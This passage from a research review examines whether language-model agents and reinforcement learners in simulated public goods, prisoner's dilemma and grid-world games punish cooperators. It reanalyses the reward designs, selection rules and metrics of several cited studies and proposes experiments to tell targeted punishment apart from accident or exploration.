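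Of these population studies, this one comes closest to showing language models punishing a cooperator that nobody had told them to punish. But it doesn't show them punishing a high contributor. The honest agents became targets after they had punished somebody, and the paper doesn't report agents attacking them just for being honest. As the paper describes the game, cheating takes nothing from the other players, so an honest agent isn't giving up anything for the group.

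Horiguchi and colleagues call the punishment of punishers a type of metanorm, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's term for norms about enforcing norms. Under Axelrod's metanorm, people punish those who fail to punish cheats, whereas the GPT-4 agents punished those who had punished cheats.

The same paper also tests selection. In each generation, the two highest-scoring agents passed on their traits twice, the middle three once and the bottom two not at all. Vengefulness fluctuated around middle values rather than climbing to the maximum, even though each act of punishment gained the punisher 70 points on its target. A likely reason is that the punisher also fell 20 points behind each of the five uninvolved agents. When survival depends on rank, it is worthwhile to punish a particular rival at the right moment, but a general readiness to punish can be a handicap.

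### Rules written by agents and by a search program

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of producing rules for a population. Six copies of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game for 40 rounds. Each agent had 10 tokens per round, and contributions to the pot were multiplied by 1.5. Each token an agent spent on punishment took 3 from the target. Every ten rounds, an "overseer" eliminated the poorest player, leaving two at the end.

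One set of runs had no rules, and in another the agents wrote their own. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which were decided by majority vote. In the third set, the agents received rules that a search program had developed in advance. The program used a language model to propose variations on the rules, tested them in simulated games and kept the ones that scored well. The score rose with wealth and survival and fell slightly with punishment. Each set had ten runs, and the researchers repeated the comparison in a grid world and a trading game.

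The search produced three rules for the public goods game. Players should contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they will do so, and follow a rule called "MinimalPunishFreeRider". Under this rule, an agent should spend one token to punish any player who gave less than 10 in the previous round, and never more than one token per round.

This rule treats anyone who gives fewer than 10 of 10 tokens as a free rider, even a player who gives 9, whom almost any other cut-off would class as a high contributor. If the punishers also obey the rule to contribute 10, they have always given more than the players they punish, so the punishment is never antisocial. But an agent that gave 5 tokens and punished someone who gave 9 would be obeying the punishment rule and still punishing antisocially.

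None of the rules that the agents wrote for themselves told one player to pay to punish another. Niranjani and colleagues write that this was never proposed in any of the 30 deliberation runs, but they searched for keywords only in the rules adopted by the end, so they would have missed a proposal that the other agents voted down. Only ten of the 30 runs were public goods games, and players in the trading game had no way to punish anyone.

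They explain the gap by suggesting that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. But the agents adopted penalties in 29 of the 30 runs. They relied on the overseer or the system to collect them, and neither could. A simpler explanation is that the prompts differed. The instructions for the search program described the punishment option and its cost, and the model that judged candidate rules was told to consider whether they used punishment strategically. The printed prompt that asked agents for amendments mentions neither the punishment option nor its cost.

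One deliberated rule concerns high contributors. In the best-scoring public goods run with deliberation, the agents voted that nobody could contribute more than 10 percent of their wealth in a round, and that any excess would go back to the giver. This would forbid large contributions early in the game, when players have little. The rule carried no penalty, and the software did not enforce it.

### Punishment without a rule, and a rule without punishment

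Niranjani and colleagues report a "conflict" of zero for every public goods run, and their appendix defines conflict as the share of all tokens that agents spent on punishment. Their other figures show that agents did punish, so the zeros can't be correct under that definition.

The clearest case is an extra experiment in which the pot multiplied contributions by 1.0, so players got back in total exactly what they put in. Contributions then can't change the group's total wealth, and only punishment can lower it. Productivity, the paper's measure of average wealth, should be exactly 0.75 if nobody punishes, because eliminated players stop earning and the group plays 180 of a possible 240 turns. Every punishment token destroys 4 of the 2,400 tokens that correspond to a productivity of 1, which gives

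punishment tokens per run = 600 × (0.75 − productivity)

| Rules | Average productivity | Implied punishment tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.654 | 58 |
| Written by the agents | 0.731 | 11 |
| Found by the search | 0.750 | about 0 |

The overall score provides a check on this because it subtracts 0.2 times the conflict. Solving for conflict from the published scores again gives 58, 11 and 0. The same calculation for the main experiment, with a multiplier of 1.5, gives about 45 tokens per run without rules, 28 with the agents' own rules and none with the evolved ones.

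So agents punished when no rule told them to, but almost never did under the evolved rules, which called for punishment, because nearly everybody contributed 10 tokens every round and there was almost no one to punish. It is unclear whether the threat of punishment was needed, since the agents might have contributed 10 simply because they were instructed to. Removing the punishment rule and keeping the other two would test this.

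The paper doesn't report whom the agents without rules punished. Few of the targets can have been high contributors, because the figures imply that these agents gave only about 1 token in 10 on average. The overseer may have given them a reason to punish, because a player only has to avoid being the poorest, and each token spent on punishment gains the punisher 2 tokens relative to its target. A generous player would be a convenient target, because giving has already made it poor and punishment would help keep it below the punisher. If this was the reason, punishment in the logs should cluster just before rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fall on players who were among the poorest.

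A fixed rule can also punish the wrong players when the game changes. Niranjani and colleagues kept the evolved rules but lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so each contributed token lost a quarter of its value. Players now helped the group by giving nothing, but the rules still called for punishing them. The agents kept contributing, and the rules that had scored best at a multiplier of 1.5 now scored worst.

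### What fixes the target

| What directs the punishment | Whom it points to | When it points to a full cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Survival by rank (Vallinder and Hughes) | a rival near the cut-off | when generosity has left that agent close to the cut-off |
| A policy chosen by vote (Gupta and colleagues) | anyone who departs from it | when the policy demands heavy fishing |
| The moralist's role (Warnakulasuriya and colleagues) | defectors and non-punishers | when the cooperator fails to punish |
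| The evolved rule (Niranjani and colleagues) | anyone who gives less than 10 tokens | never, while contributing benefits the group |

An experimenter can change the selection rule, the assigned roles or the written rules without changing the rest of the game. If agents punish because survival depends on rank, they should punish less when everyone above a fixed total survives. Roles and written rules can be tested by reversing the instruction, so that agents are told to punish whoever gave the most. A model that complies just as readily has no strong inclination of its own about whom to punish. Hesitation or refusal shows that the model already had an inclination, which the original instruction matched.

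## Reinforcement learners that punish for their own reward

A reinforcement learner repeats actions that brought it reward, so if it keeps punishing cooperators, either punishing them brings reward or the agent is still trying out different actions. In several experiments, however, the designers chose a reward that already favours punishing one kind of target.

### A prisoner's dilemma in which agents can punish cooperators

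*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) lets agents punish cooperators as freely as defectors. Five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. A punishment stage follows every round. Under direct punishment, the two partners decide whether to punish each other. Under third-party punishment, two randomly chosen outsiders each decide whether to punish one of the partners.

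Each agent has separate neural networks for playing and for punishing. The punishing network receives only the last moves of the two players in the game it is judging. It can therefore tell a cooperator from a defector, but it can't recognise individuals or know who punished it earlier. For each situation, the network estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and it corrects the estimate after every move:

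new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + 0.9 × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it explores, which means that it picks an action at random.

An agent that punishes loses 10 points, and its target loses 3. If the target had defected, the punisher gets points back. Dasgupta and Musolesi tried refunds of 7 and 12 points.

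| Target | Change for the punisher | Change for the target | Punisher's gain relative to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | −10 | −3 | −7 |
| Defector, refund of 7 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Defector, refund of 12 | +2 | −3 | +5 |

In the human experiments, punishment usually hurt the target more than the punisher. Here, an agent that punishes a cooperator loses points and falls behind its target, so neither a selfish nor a spiteful agent has a reason to do it.

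With the refund of 7, agents never learned to punish, and every population ended in defection. The little punishment that remained fell entirely on defectors, but only because no cooperators were left.

With the refund of 12, populations using direct punishment at first directed much of their punishment at cooperators. After about episode 140, agents began to learn that punishing defectors was profitable, and they eventually punished only defectors. Cooperation rose steeply around episode 350, and punishment became rare because few defectors remained. Third-party punishers did better at the start, when they directed more of their punishment at defectors, but they never completely stopped punishing cooperators.

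So these agents learned whom to punish, but from a reward that the designers had made depend on that choice. The experiment fairly tests whether agents can learn to spare cooperators when punishing them greatly reduces the agents' own reward. It can't show whom they would punish if punishing a cooperator reduced that reward as much as punishing a defector.

### Were the early punishers aiming at cooperators?

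Dasgupta and Musolesi describe the early phase as "pervasive unjust punishment". They measure it by the share of all punishment that falls on defectors, which depends heavily on how many defectors there are. If nine agents in ten cooperate and everyone punishes at random, 90 percent of the punishment falls on cooperators even though nobody is targeting them.

Under direct punishment, the chance that an agent gets punished after cooperating or defecting is a better measure. Let *P* be the share of opportunities in which agents punish, *J* the share of punishment that falls on defectors and *C* the share of moves that are cooperative. Then

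chance of punishment after cooperating = *P* × (1 − *J*) / *C*

chance of punishment after defecting = *P* × *J* / (1 − *C*)

Dasgupta and Musolesi plot all three quantities over time, so anyone with their data could calculate both chances. The early phase is the most interesting because defection was common then. If 70 percent of moves were defections, punishment that ignored the other agent's move would hit defectors 70 percent of the time. A clearly lower share would mean that agents were singling out cooperators and losing 10 points each time they punished one.

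Exploration complicates this, because the punishing network chose at random 89 percent of the time at first and never less than 20 percent. Half of those random choices would be to punish, so agents would punish at least 10 percent of cooperators by accident, even after learning to spare them. If nine in ten agents cooperated, which is roughly the final share in the direct-punishment populations, exploration would produce as much accidental punishment of cooperators as there was punishment of defectors.

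That doesn't fit the finding that these populations ended up punishing only defectors, unless the counts leave out exploratory moves. If they do, exploration can't explain why third-party punishers kept punishing cooperators either. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation rose so quickly in those populations that agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. This would explain why some agents never learned to punish defectors. It explains less well why they didn't learn to spare cooperators, since they met plenty of cooperators and lost 10 points each time they punished one. The code is public, so a rerun that marks every exploratory move could show whether exploration accounts for the punishment of cooperators.

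In some versions, agents also choose their partners by reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi expected that this might encourage punishment of cooperators, as Pleasant and Barclay had found in people. But punishment in this game doesn't damage the target's reputation, so agents can't use it to make a rival less attractive as a partner. Punishing a cooperator also lowers the punisher's own reputation by 3 points.

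### Learners whose targets the designer fixed

The model in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) excludes antisocial punishment by design, since no agent can punish a cooperator. It places 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and learns only whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors never punish, while cooperators automatically punish neighbouring defectors with a fixed probability, 20 percent in most runs.

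The results still show how an automatic duty to punish can hurt cooperators. Without punishment, about 47 percent of agents cooperated. Punishment raised that share when punishers lost few points, but when they lost 0.4 points per punishment, cooperation died out unless the fine was above roughly 0.62. A cooperator next to a defector already earns 0.1 points less from that neighbour than it would by defecting, and it loses another 0.08 on average through the duty to punish. Agents could avoid that further loss only by defecting, and many learned to do so.

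In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent first trains a separate network to learn which actions of another agent would most reduce its own reward. The network gives each possible action a probability, which is higher for more harmful actions. A fixed rule classifies an action as defection if its probability is above the average for all the actions available to the other agent. The rule then imposes a fine that grows with the estimated harm, and it punishes less often when earlier fines haven't reduced defection.

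The agent therefore learns what harms it, but its designers decided that it should punish whoever does the harm. In a public goods game where players could contribute nothing, everything, or one of two amounts in between, the rule set a full fine for contributing nothing, 79 and 70 percent of the full fine for the two partial contributions, and no fine for contributing everything. When Tang and colleagues paired a trained agent with scripted opponents, it often punished one that always defected and spared one that always cooperated.

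Because the threshold is relative, the rule can label a player a defector even when no one is free riding. At least one action always has an above-average probability unless the network rates all actions as equally harmful. If players could give only 8, 9 or 10 of their 10 tokens, a working network would presumably flag the player who gave 8, much as Niranjani and colleagues' evolved rule did.

The mathematics of their game also shows how much antisocial punishment cooperation can survive. Five agents each keep or contribute 1 token, and the pot triples. A contributor gets 0.6 tokens of its own contribution back, so contributing costs 0.4. If the four others each fine a defector an amount δ, contributing pays as long as 4δ is greater than 0.4, or δ greater than 0.1. Now suppose that contributors also get fined, but only a fraction *q* as often as defectors. The condition becomes

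4δ × (1 − *q*) > 0.4

With the fine of 0.7 that Tang and colleagues used in this game, *q* can be as high as 0.85 before contributing is no longer worthwhile. With a fine of 0.2, the limit is 0.5. In theory, contributing can remain worthwhile under harsh fines despite a lot of misdirected punishment, as long as defectors are still punished clearly more. Actual learners need a wider margin. In the simulations, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when punishing took little from the punisher's own reward.

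In one check that comes close to testing misdirected punishment, they replaced the trained network with a random one, so that agents fined arbitrary actions. The table shows the group's total reward in four grid games, excluding fines and the reward agents lost by issuing them.

| Game | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 |
| Sequential Snowdrift Game | 119.6 | 31.8 |
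| Sequential Stag Hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 |

The totals exclude fines, so the agents must have behaved differently. They presumably learned to avoid whatever actions the random network flagged, including useful ones. Arbitrary punishment was enough to ruin these groups, even though no agent had any motive to punish generous ones.

Tang and colleagues also gave several standard learning methods a plain punishment action and let them learn how to use it. Most failed to learn to punish usefully. One method gives agents a bonus for punishing in line with the group. In the Coin Game, where agents should leave each other's coins alone, both agents trained this way ended up punishing every action and neglecting the coins, because the bonus was worth more to them.

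### Who contributes in Cleanup and Harvest

Cooperation is a single labelled move in a prisoner's dilemma, but agents in a grid world contribute through how they spend their time, so an observer has to infer who contributed. Researchers often use two grid-world games, Cleanup and Harvest, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In both, agents walk around a map and collect apples worth 1 point each.

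In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Pollution builds up steadily, and an agent has to leave the orchard to remove it. The high contributor is the agent that cleans the most. Free riders stay in the orchard and eat the apples that the high contributor's cleaning lets grow.

In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. In a variant called HarvestPatch, a patch never regrows once an agent eats its last apple. The high contributor is the agent that leaves the last apples uneaten and moves to another patch.

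*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) turns both descriptions into measures. In Cleanup, the measure is the amount of pollution an agent removes. In HarvestPatch, it is an abstention score. An agent that never eats the last apple of a patch scores 1, and each last apple it eats lowers the score, with a larger drop early in the game.

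The agents have access to neither measure. McKee and colleagues' agents receive only an image of the 15 by 15 squares around them, so an agent in the orchard may not see who is at the river. Restraint in Harvest is even harder to recognise, because agents contribute by not eating apples. An agent may have no information that the neighbour it fires at is restrained.

### What a hit is worth

In the versions of both games that McKee and colleagues and later researchers use, firing the punishment beam costs 1 point and a hit takes 50 from the target. The apples, the river and the positions of the agents stay as they were. Whether a hit pays at that moment depends entirely on how the designer has defined the shooter's reward. For a group of five, the immediate values are:

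| What the shooter's reward counts | Immediate change from one hit |
|---|---|
| Its own points | −1 |
| Its own points minus the target's | +49 |
| Its own points minus the average of the other four | +11.5 |
| Everyone's points added together | −51 |

A purely selfish agent gains nothing immediately from hitting another agent, and gains later only if the target changes its behaviour in a way that benefits it. In Cleanup, a selfish agent therefore has a possible reason to hit free riders, who might then start cleaning, and a reason not to hit cleaners, who might stop.

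Agents have only a weak reason to punish even free riders. McKee and colleagues draw groups of five from a population of 30, so an agent that punishes a free rider has only a 4 in 29 chance of meeting the same free rider in its next game. If the free rider stopped free riding, other agents would get most of the benefit.

An agent whose reward is its lead over the target gains 49 points from any hit, whether the target is a cleaner or a free rider. It doesn't need to aim well, because a shot raises the reward on average if it hits more than 2 percent of the time, or 8 percent if the reward compares the shooter with the average of the others. Such an agent should learn to fire almost constantly at whoever is nearby, hitting cleaners along with everyone else.

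If an agent's reward depends on its rank, it matters whom the agent punishes, as it did in Vallinder and Hughes's donation game. In Cleanup, cleaners tend to be behind because they spend time at the river while others eat. An agent rewarded for rank would therefore mostly fire at successful harvesters, who are often free riders.

### Beams that remove a rival

Hughes and colleagues note that the beam in earlier work temporarily removed the target from the game instead of fining it. Removal changes a selfish agent's incentives, because the rival can't eat apples while it is gone.

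Suppose a neighbour eats one apple every five steps, and hitting the neighbour removes it for 25 steps. That leaves five more apples for the other agents. If the shooter loses 1 point by firing, it comes out ahead once it gets two of those apples. It doesn't have to care how its score compares with others', and no other agent has to learn to behave differently. A beam that only pushes the target away from a tree gives the same kind of benefit, but a smaller one.

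In Cleanup, a selfish agent should still spare cleaners, since removing one leads to more pollution and fewer apples. In Harvest, however, an agent that eats slowly and has a patch to itself will be surrounded by uneaten apples, and a newcomer that removes it can eat them all. High contributors would then be hit more often than careless agents, who have already stripped their patches. On a chart of hits by target, this would look just like hostility to restraint, but the newcomer would fire just as readily at a greedy agent that had only just arrived at a full patch.

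The same newcomer gains much less from fining another agent. The target loses 50 points but stays where it is and keeps eating. Over many games it may learn to avoid other agents, but that benefit comes late and the shooter shares it with everyone else. Results from games with a removal beam are therefore weak evidence about games with a fining beam.

### Selfish, envious and kind agents

McKee and colleagues trained populations of selfish agents in both games. Early in training, the agents used the beam so often that their total rewards were negative, but they quickly learned to stop.

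Chance is enough to explain the early firing. An untrained agent in HarvestPatch picks roughly at random among eight actions, one of which is the beam, so it fires about 125 times in a game of 1,000 steps. It loses 125 points by firing and another 50 each time it is hit, so it would have to collect many apples to make up for this. Firing then declined, as expected for agents that count only their own points.

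In Cleanup, the trained selfish populations still averaged −9.9 points per group. If the figure counts only apples and beams, the loss must come from the beam, because nothing else in the rules subtracts points. Ten stray shots per game, or one hit every five games, would be enough to account for it. These agents had also failed to keep the river clean, so there were hardly any contributors to hit.

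The same study gives other agents social preferences. Each has a target split between its own reward and the average reward of the others, and it loses points when the actual split differs. The targets range from keeping everything to giving everything away. McKee and colleagues mention competitive preferences, under which an agent would maximize its lead, but they didn't train any agents with them. Their experiment therefore doesn't include the agent that gains 49 points from every hit.

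Agents with more generous preferences cleaned up more pollution and spared more apples. McKee and colleagues recorded these contributions over 100 games for one mixed population in each environment, but they don't report how often agents of each kind were hit. Counting the hits in the same games and comparing them with each agent's contribution would give a targeting slope like Teo's.

Hughes and colleagues' agents dislike inequality. For such an agent,

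reward = own points − α × average amount by which others are ahead − β × average amount by which others are behind

The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Both compare recent points, with older ones counting for less. Suppose that a rival in a group of five is 8 points ahead of an agent with the envy term. If the agent hits the rival, the rival falls to 41 points behind. The agent gains at most 2α for that step from erasing the 8-point lead and nothing from the rest of the fine, and it loses 1 point by firing. If it also has the guilt term, it loses about 10β because the rival is now so far behind.

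Envy thus gives an agent a reason to hit those who are ahead, and guilt gives it a reason to spare those who are behind. As long as cleaning leaves an agent with fewer apples, both protect the cleaner. In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues found that guilt raised cooperation and envy did not. They compared the group's total reward, contributions and equality, from which we can't tell who was hit.

Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi (2023), in *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adjust this reward for what they call the other agent's intention. They estimate how much the other agent's last action changed the scene, compared with the most disruptive action it could have taken. The larger the change, the more weight inequality between the two agents has in the reward. The estimate doesn't depend on whether the change was good or bad, so cleaning the river and stripping a tree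 can both count as strongly intended.

In principle, this could turn an agent against a cleaner, but only if the cleaner were also ahead in points. A cleaner that is behind would cause stronger guilt instead. It isn't clear which of these feelings the agents had. Alamiyan-Harandi and colleagues describe them as averse to being ahead, but the coefficient they list for Cleanup and Harvest is the one their formula applies to being behind. It is only 0.05, so the immediate relief from hitting a rival who is 8 points ahead would be about 0.1 points, much less than what the agent loses by firing.

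They compare the methods by the total reward of the group, fines included.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 470.9 | 622.2 |
| Inequity-averse | 401.6 | 494.7 |
| Kindness-based | 757.4 | 678.5 |

The inequity-averse agents earned 127.5 points less than the selfish ones in Harvest. They may have eaten that many fewer apples, or two or three extra hits could account for the difference, since each hit destroys 51 points. The totals don't show whether these agents fired more often or at whom.

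### Why beam counts are not enough

Counting how often agents fire would answer the first of those questions but not the second. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward under which the target should matter. The agents all pursue one objective, in which a point counts for more when it goes to a poorer agent. The main results for Cleanup and Harvest are how many apples the agents ate and how equally they shared the rewards.

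In one tested setting, the objective is the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected rewards. A 50-point fine would lower it by about 0.13 if taken from an agent that expects 400 points, and by about 0.69 if taken from one that expects 100. Agents trained this way should therefore avoid hitting anyone, especially a cleaner with a low expected reward. A total beam count could confirm that they rarely fire, but it wouldn't show whether the few remaining hits fell on the cleaner or on the harvester with the highest reward.

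Sorting the hits by target helps, but raw counts can still mislead because some agents are harder to reach than others. In a group with one cleaner and four harvesters, for example, agents might land 4 hits on the cleaner and 32 on the harvesters. The cleaner makes up a fifth of the group but takes only a ninth of the hits. This may not mean that agents are less inclined to punish it, since it spends most of its time at the river, where few of them can reach it.

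| Agents | Steps within reach of a beam | Hits | Hits per 100 steps within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cleaner | 200 | 4 | 2 |
| Four harvesters | 3,200 | 32 | 1 |

Once the cleaner is within reach, other agents hit it twice as often as they hit a harvester. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because if agents crowd together at the river bank, a cleaner may receive many hits only because it is in the way.

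To rule out exploration, an experimenter can stop the training, make every agent take its preferred action and count the hits again. To account for accidental hits, the experimenter can keep the recorded movements of all agents, fire the same number of shots at random moments and count how many would have hit a cleaner. Only hits beyond that number suggest that the agents were aiming at cleaners.

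Competition for space is the hardest explanation to rule out, because contributing affects where an agent stands and how many apples are around it. An experimenter could test it with scripted agents, like those Tang and colleagues used as opponents. Two of them would stand at the same spot on the river bank, one cleaning and the other making the same movements without cleaning anything, with the supply of apples kept the same in both cases. If trained agents hit the working cleaner more often, they are responding to the cleaning itself.

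## Reinforcement learners that copy the group's punishments

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that gain reward by punishing whoever the group tends to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi's refund made it profitable to punish defectors, but this reward can favor punishing anyone, depending on whom the group has punished before. If agents happen to punish cooperators early in training, they may learn to keep punishing them because the others do.

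### How the Classifier Norm Model works

Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model combines a public record of punishment, a classifier that each agent trains on that record, and a bonus for agreeing with the classifier.

Agents punish by firing a beam. Whenever one agent has another within range and could fire, the software adds an entry to the record, listing who could have hit whom, what the possible shooter saw, and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. Every agent receives the whole record, including events it didn't witness.

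Each agent then trains its own classifier, a neural network that looks at the scene *c* in front of a possible shooter and outputs Ψ(*c*), the probability that the group would punish there. With *z* = 1 if the shooter fired and 0 if it didn't, training minimises

loss = −average of [*z* × log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) × log(1 − Ψ(*c*))]

The loss is low when the classifier gives high probabilities to scenes in which somebody fired and low probabilities to the rest.

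The classifier affects behaviour through an extra reward, Ω:

- +α if the agent punishes and Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5
- −β if the agent punishes and Ψ(*c*) is below 0.5
- 0 if the agent doesn't punish

The agent learns to maximise the expected sum of 0.99^*t* × (points from the game + Ω) over all time steps *t*. It is not penalised for sparing a target that the classifier labels as punishable, so these agents have no duty to punish, unlike the moralists in Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' simulations.

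In one of the two games, α is 1, β is 2, and an apple is worth 1 point, so hitting an agent that the group disapproves of earns as much as eating an apple, and hitting anyone else loses the value of two apples. The listed rules deduct no points for firing, though it uses up a step, so this isn't costly punishment in the usual sense.

Agents also have a selfish reason to fire, because the target can't compete for food while it is frozen or removed. The first hit freezes it for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from it and removes it for another 25 steps.

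### Two games in which the group must choose a project

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a map with 384 berry patches. Each patch grows red, green or blue berries, and agents can replant it in another colour. Berries of a given colour grow faster when more patches have that colour. Under the printed growth rule, the map produces about 0.37 berries per step if every patch has the same colour and 0.12 if the three colours have equal shares. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 points for a green one, so they disagree about which colour to plant. Each agent would also rather eat berries than replant patches.

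Clean Up with Startup Problem is the Cleanup game with two kinds of pollution instead of one. Apples don't grow if the agents clean both kinds equally, so the group has to settle on one. (The growth formula in the appendix gives almost the same rate at every ratio of the two, so it probably contains a misprint.)

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and it can turn grey when it eats. The others can usually tell from its colour whether it works for the majority's project, works for the minority's or free-rides.

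In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent's colour is not a fully reliable sign of whether it plants. A coloured agent that eats a berry turns grey with a probability equal to the share of patches outside the most common colour. When the three colours are equally common, two out of three planters look like free riders after eating one berry. When the most common colour covers 90 percent of patches, one in ten does. Vinitsky and colleagues added this rule because agents had learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid being mistaken for free riders.

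### Is an agent that works on the other project a cooperator?

An agent that plants green in a mostly red field may work as hard as any other agent. If so, it is a high contributor when contribution is measured by effort, and a free rider that punishes it is punishing antisocially.

Replanting a berry patch in a less common color can reduce the food supply. If 300 patches are red, 50 are green and 34 are blue, replanting one red patch in green slows the red berries more than it speeds up the green ones, and total growth falls by about half a percent. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, cleaning the other kind of pollution likewise brings the two kinds closer to the balance at which apples stop growing.

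These games differ from the ordinary public goods game, where every contributed token helps the group. Agents that punish minority contributors in these games may be protecting the public good from work that undoes their own. We can therefore learn something about hostility to effort from these games, but much less about hostility to benefiting others.

### Who received the punishment

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 populations in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 in Clean Up with Startup Problem, and compared them with the same kind of learner without the classifier's bonus. With the bonus, the most common berry colour in Allelopathic Harvest eventually filled more than half of the patches on average, and groups in Clean Up concentrated better on one kind of pollution. Learners with the bonus also earned more points in both games, even after losses from punishment.

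The agents achieved this without firing less. The number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up with Startup Problem, so Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the agents must have used the beam differently.

In Allelopathic Harvest, free riders were more likely to be hit than agents that planted the majority colour. Agents that planted the second most common colour were also more likely to be hit than those in the majority, even though they were working. The classifier's bonus strengthened both differences, so it gave agents a reason to plant the majority colour as well as a reason to work.

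The calculation uses Bayes' rule to correct for how common each colour is, which makes it better than a raw count of hits, but it doesn't necessarily correct for how often agents of each colour come within range. Vinitsky and colleagues plot the two differences but don't discuss whether agents punished minority planters more or less than free riders. Subtracting one curve from the other would show this. If minority planters received more punishment, an agent in the minority would have been safer not planting.

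The reported results for Clean Up with Startup Problem include only the total number of hits, so it is unknown whether agents punished those who worked hard at cleaning up the other kind of pollution. The reward should have the same effect there once the classifier has learned to classify one colour as deserving punishment.

### How a few early hits can become a norm

At the start of training, agents fire more or less at random, and some colours get hit slightly more often than others by chance. The classifier can turn this into a rule because of a detail of its training. Hits are much rarer than decisions not to fire, so Vinitsky and colleagues sample 32 hits and 1,024 non-hits at a time and average the loss over each set separately. The two sets then have equal weight. If the classifier recognised nothing but colours, its best prediction for a colour would be

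Ψ = share of all hits / (share of all hits + share of all non-hits)

where both shares are those of that colour. The result is above 0.5 whenever agents of that colour get hit more often than the average agent.

The following example has 1,000 chances to punish. At first, the group punishes free riders the most. Then the outcome changes for six of the chances to punish minority planters, so that the shooter fires.

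| Target | Chances to punish | Hits at first | Ψ at first | Hits after the change | Ψ after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority planters | 600 | 28 | 0.48 | 28 | 0.45 |
| Minority planters | 200 | 8 | 0.44 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Free riders | 200 | 14 | 0.59 | 14 | 0.56 |

With the values from Allelopathic Harvest, α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, an agent at first loses 0.4 points by hitting a minority planter. After six more hits, the same action gains it 0.2 points. Agents then have a reason to hit minority planters more often, the record fills with such hits, and the classifier becomes more certain. Without the equal weighting, the classifier would predict a probability of only 0.07 for minority planters, and nobody would earn a bonus for hitting them.

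Real training is less fragile than the example because the classifier learns from many batches, so a fluke in one will often disappear in the next. Its input is also a whole image, not just a colour. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first norm may be as simple as hitting agents of one colour, or hitting anyone who might compete for a visible berry. In the second case, agents that first fired for selfish reasons would have taught the whole group to treat being near food as an offence.

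The equal weighting also means that the classifier can't label every agent as approved while some agents get hit more often than others. Even if there are no free riders, it will label as disapproved whichever recognisable kind of agent receives the most hits per member. The fixed rule that Tang and colleagues used to identify defectors had much the same weakness.

### When the group settles on a poor norm

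Vinitsky and colleagues call this amplification of early patterns a bandwagon effect, and it doesn't always favour the best project. Some populations in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early and punish free riders, the classifier learns to label planting blue as approved, and the group keeps planting it.

We can estimate how bad this is from the printed growth rule, assuming that all agents eat equally and take whatever grows. An all-blue map yields about 0.37 points per step for the whole group, an all-red or all-green map yields 0.55, and an even mixture of the three colours yields only 0.16. The blue norm is therefore a third worse than the best outcome but more than twice as good as no agreement.

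An agent that starts planting red in a blue field would be leading the group towards a better outcome, but it would make things worse first. If red fills a share *x* of the patches and blue fills the rest, then

group income relative to all blue = 1.5*x*² + (1 − *x*)²

Income falls to 60 percent of its starting level when *x* is 0.4, and recovers fully only when *x* reaches 0.8. The first agents to plant red therefore reduce everyone's food, and if the classifier has learned to label their colour as punishable, the others earn a bonus for hitting them. An observer who saw only the final red field would probably call these early planters cooperators, but not one who measured the harvest in the few minutes after they planted.

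Boyd and Richerson argued that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, and these agents are a concrete case where this happens without anyone intending it. Gupta and colleagues mention a similar idea from research on cultural evolution, that ways of punishing can spread within a group through conformity. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* proposes that people may also learn them by watching others.

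### What happens when the classifier keeps learning

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier partway through, after 50 million steps in Clean Up with Startup Problem. When they kept training it, the groups' income rose steeply and then quickly fell.

They aren't sure why, but one of their explanations is that the classifier learned to recommend punishing cooperators. Free riding falls quickly early in training, so the shots that agents still fire at random mostly hit agents that are working. The classifier then learns from a record in which most punished agents are cooperators.

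The weighting makes this more plausible. If all agents work and get hit at random, the classifier can't distinguish scenes with a hit from scenes without one, so its output should stay around 0.5, where the bonus starts. Small random variations would be enough to push the output for some cooperators above that threshold. With unweighted data, the output would stay close to the low overall rate of hits.

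Their other explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned about examples it no longer sees. Once free riders have disappeared, the classifier may forget that the group disapproves of them, and free riding can return. Showing the classifier pictures of both cooperators and free riders throughout training could distinguish the two explanations. If its prediction for cooperators rises above 0.5, the first explanation is right. If its prediction for free riders falls while its prediction for cooperators stays below 0.5, the classifier has forgotten.

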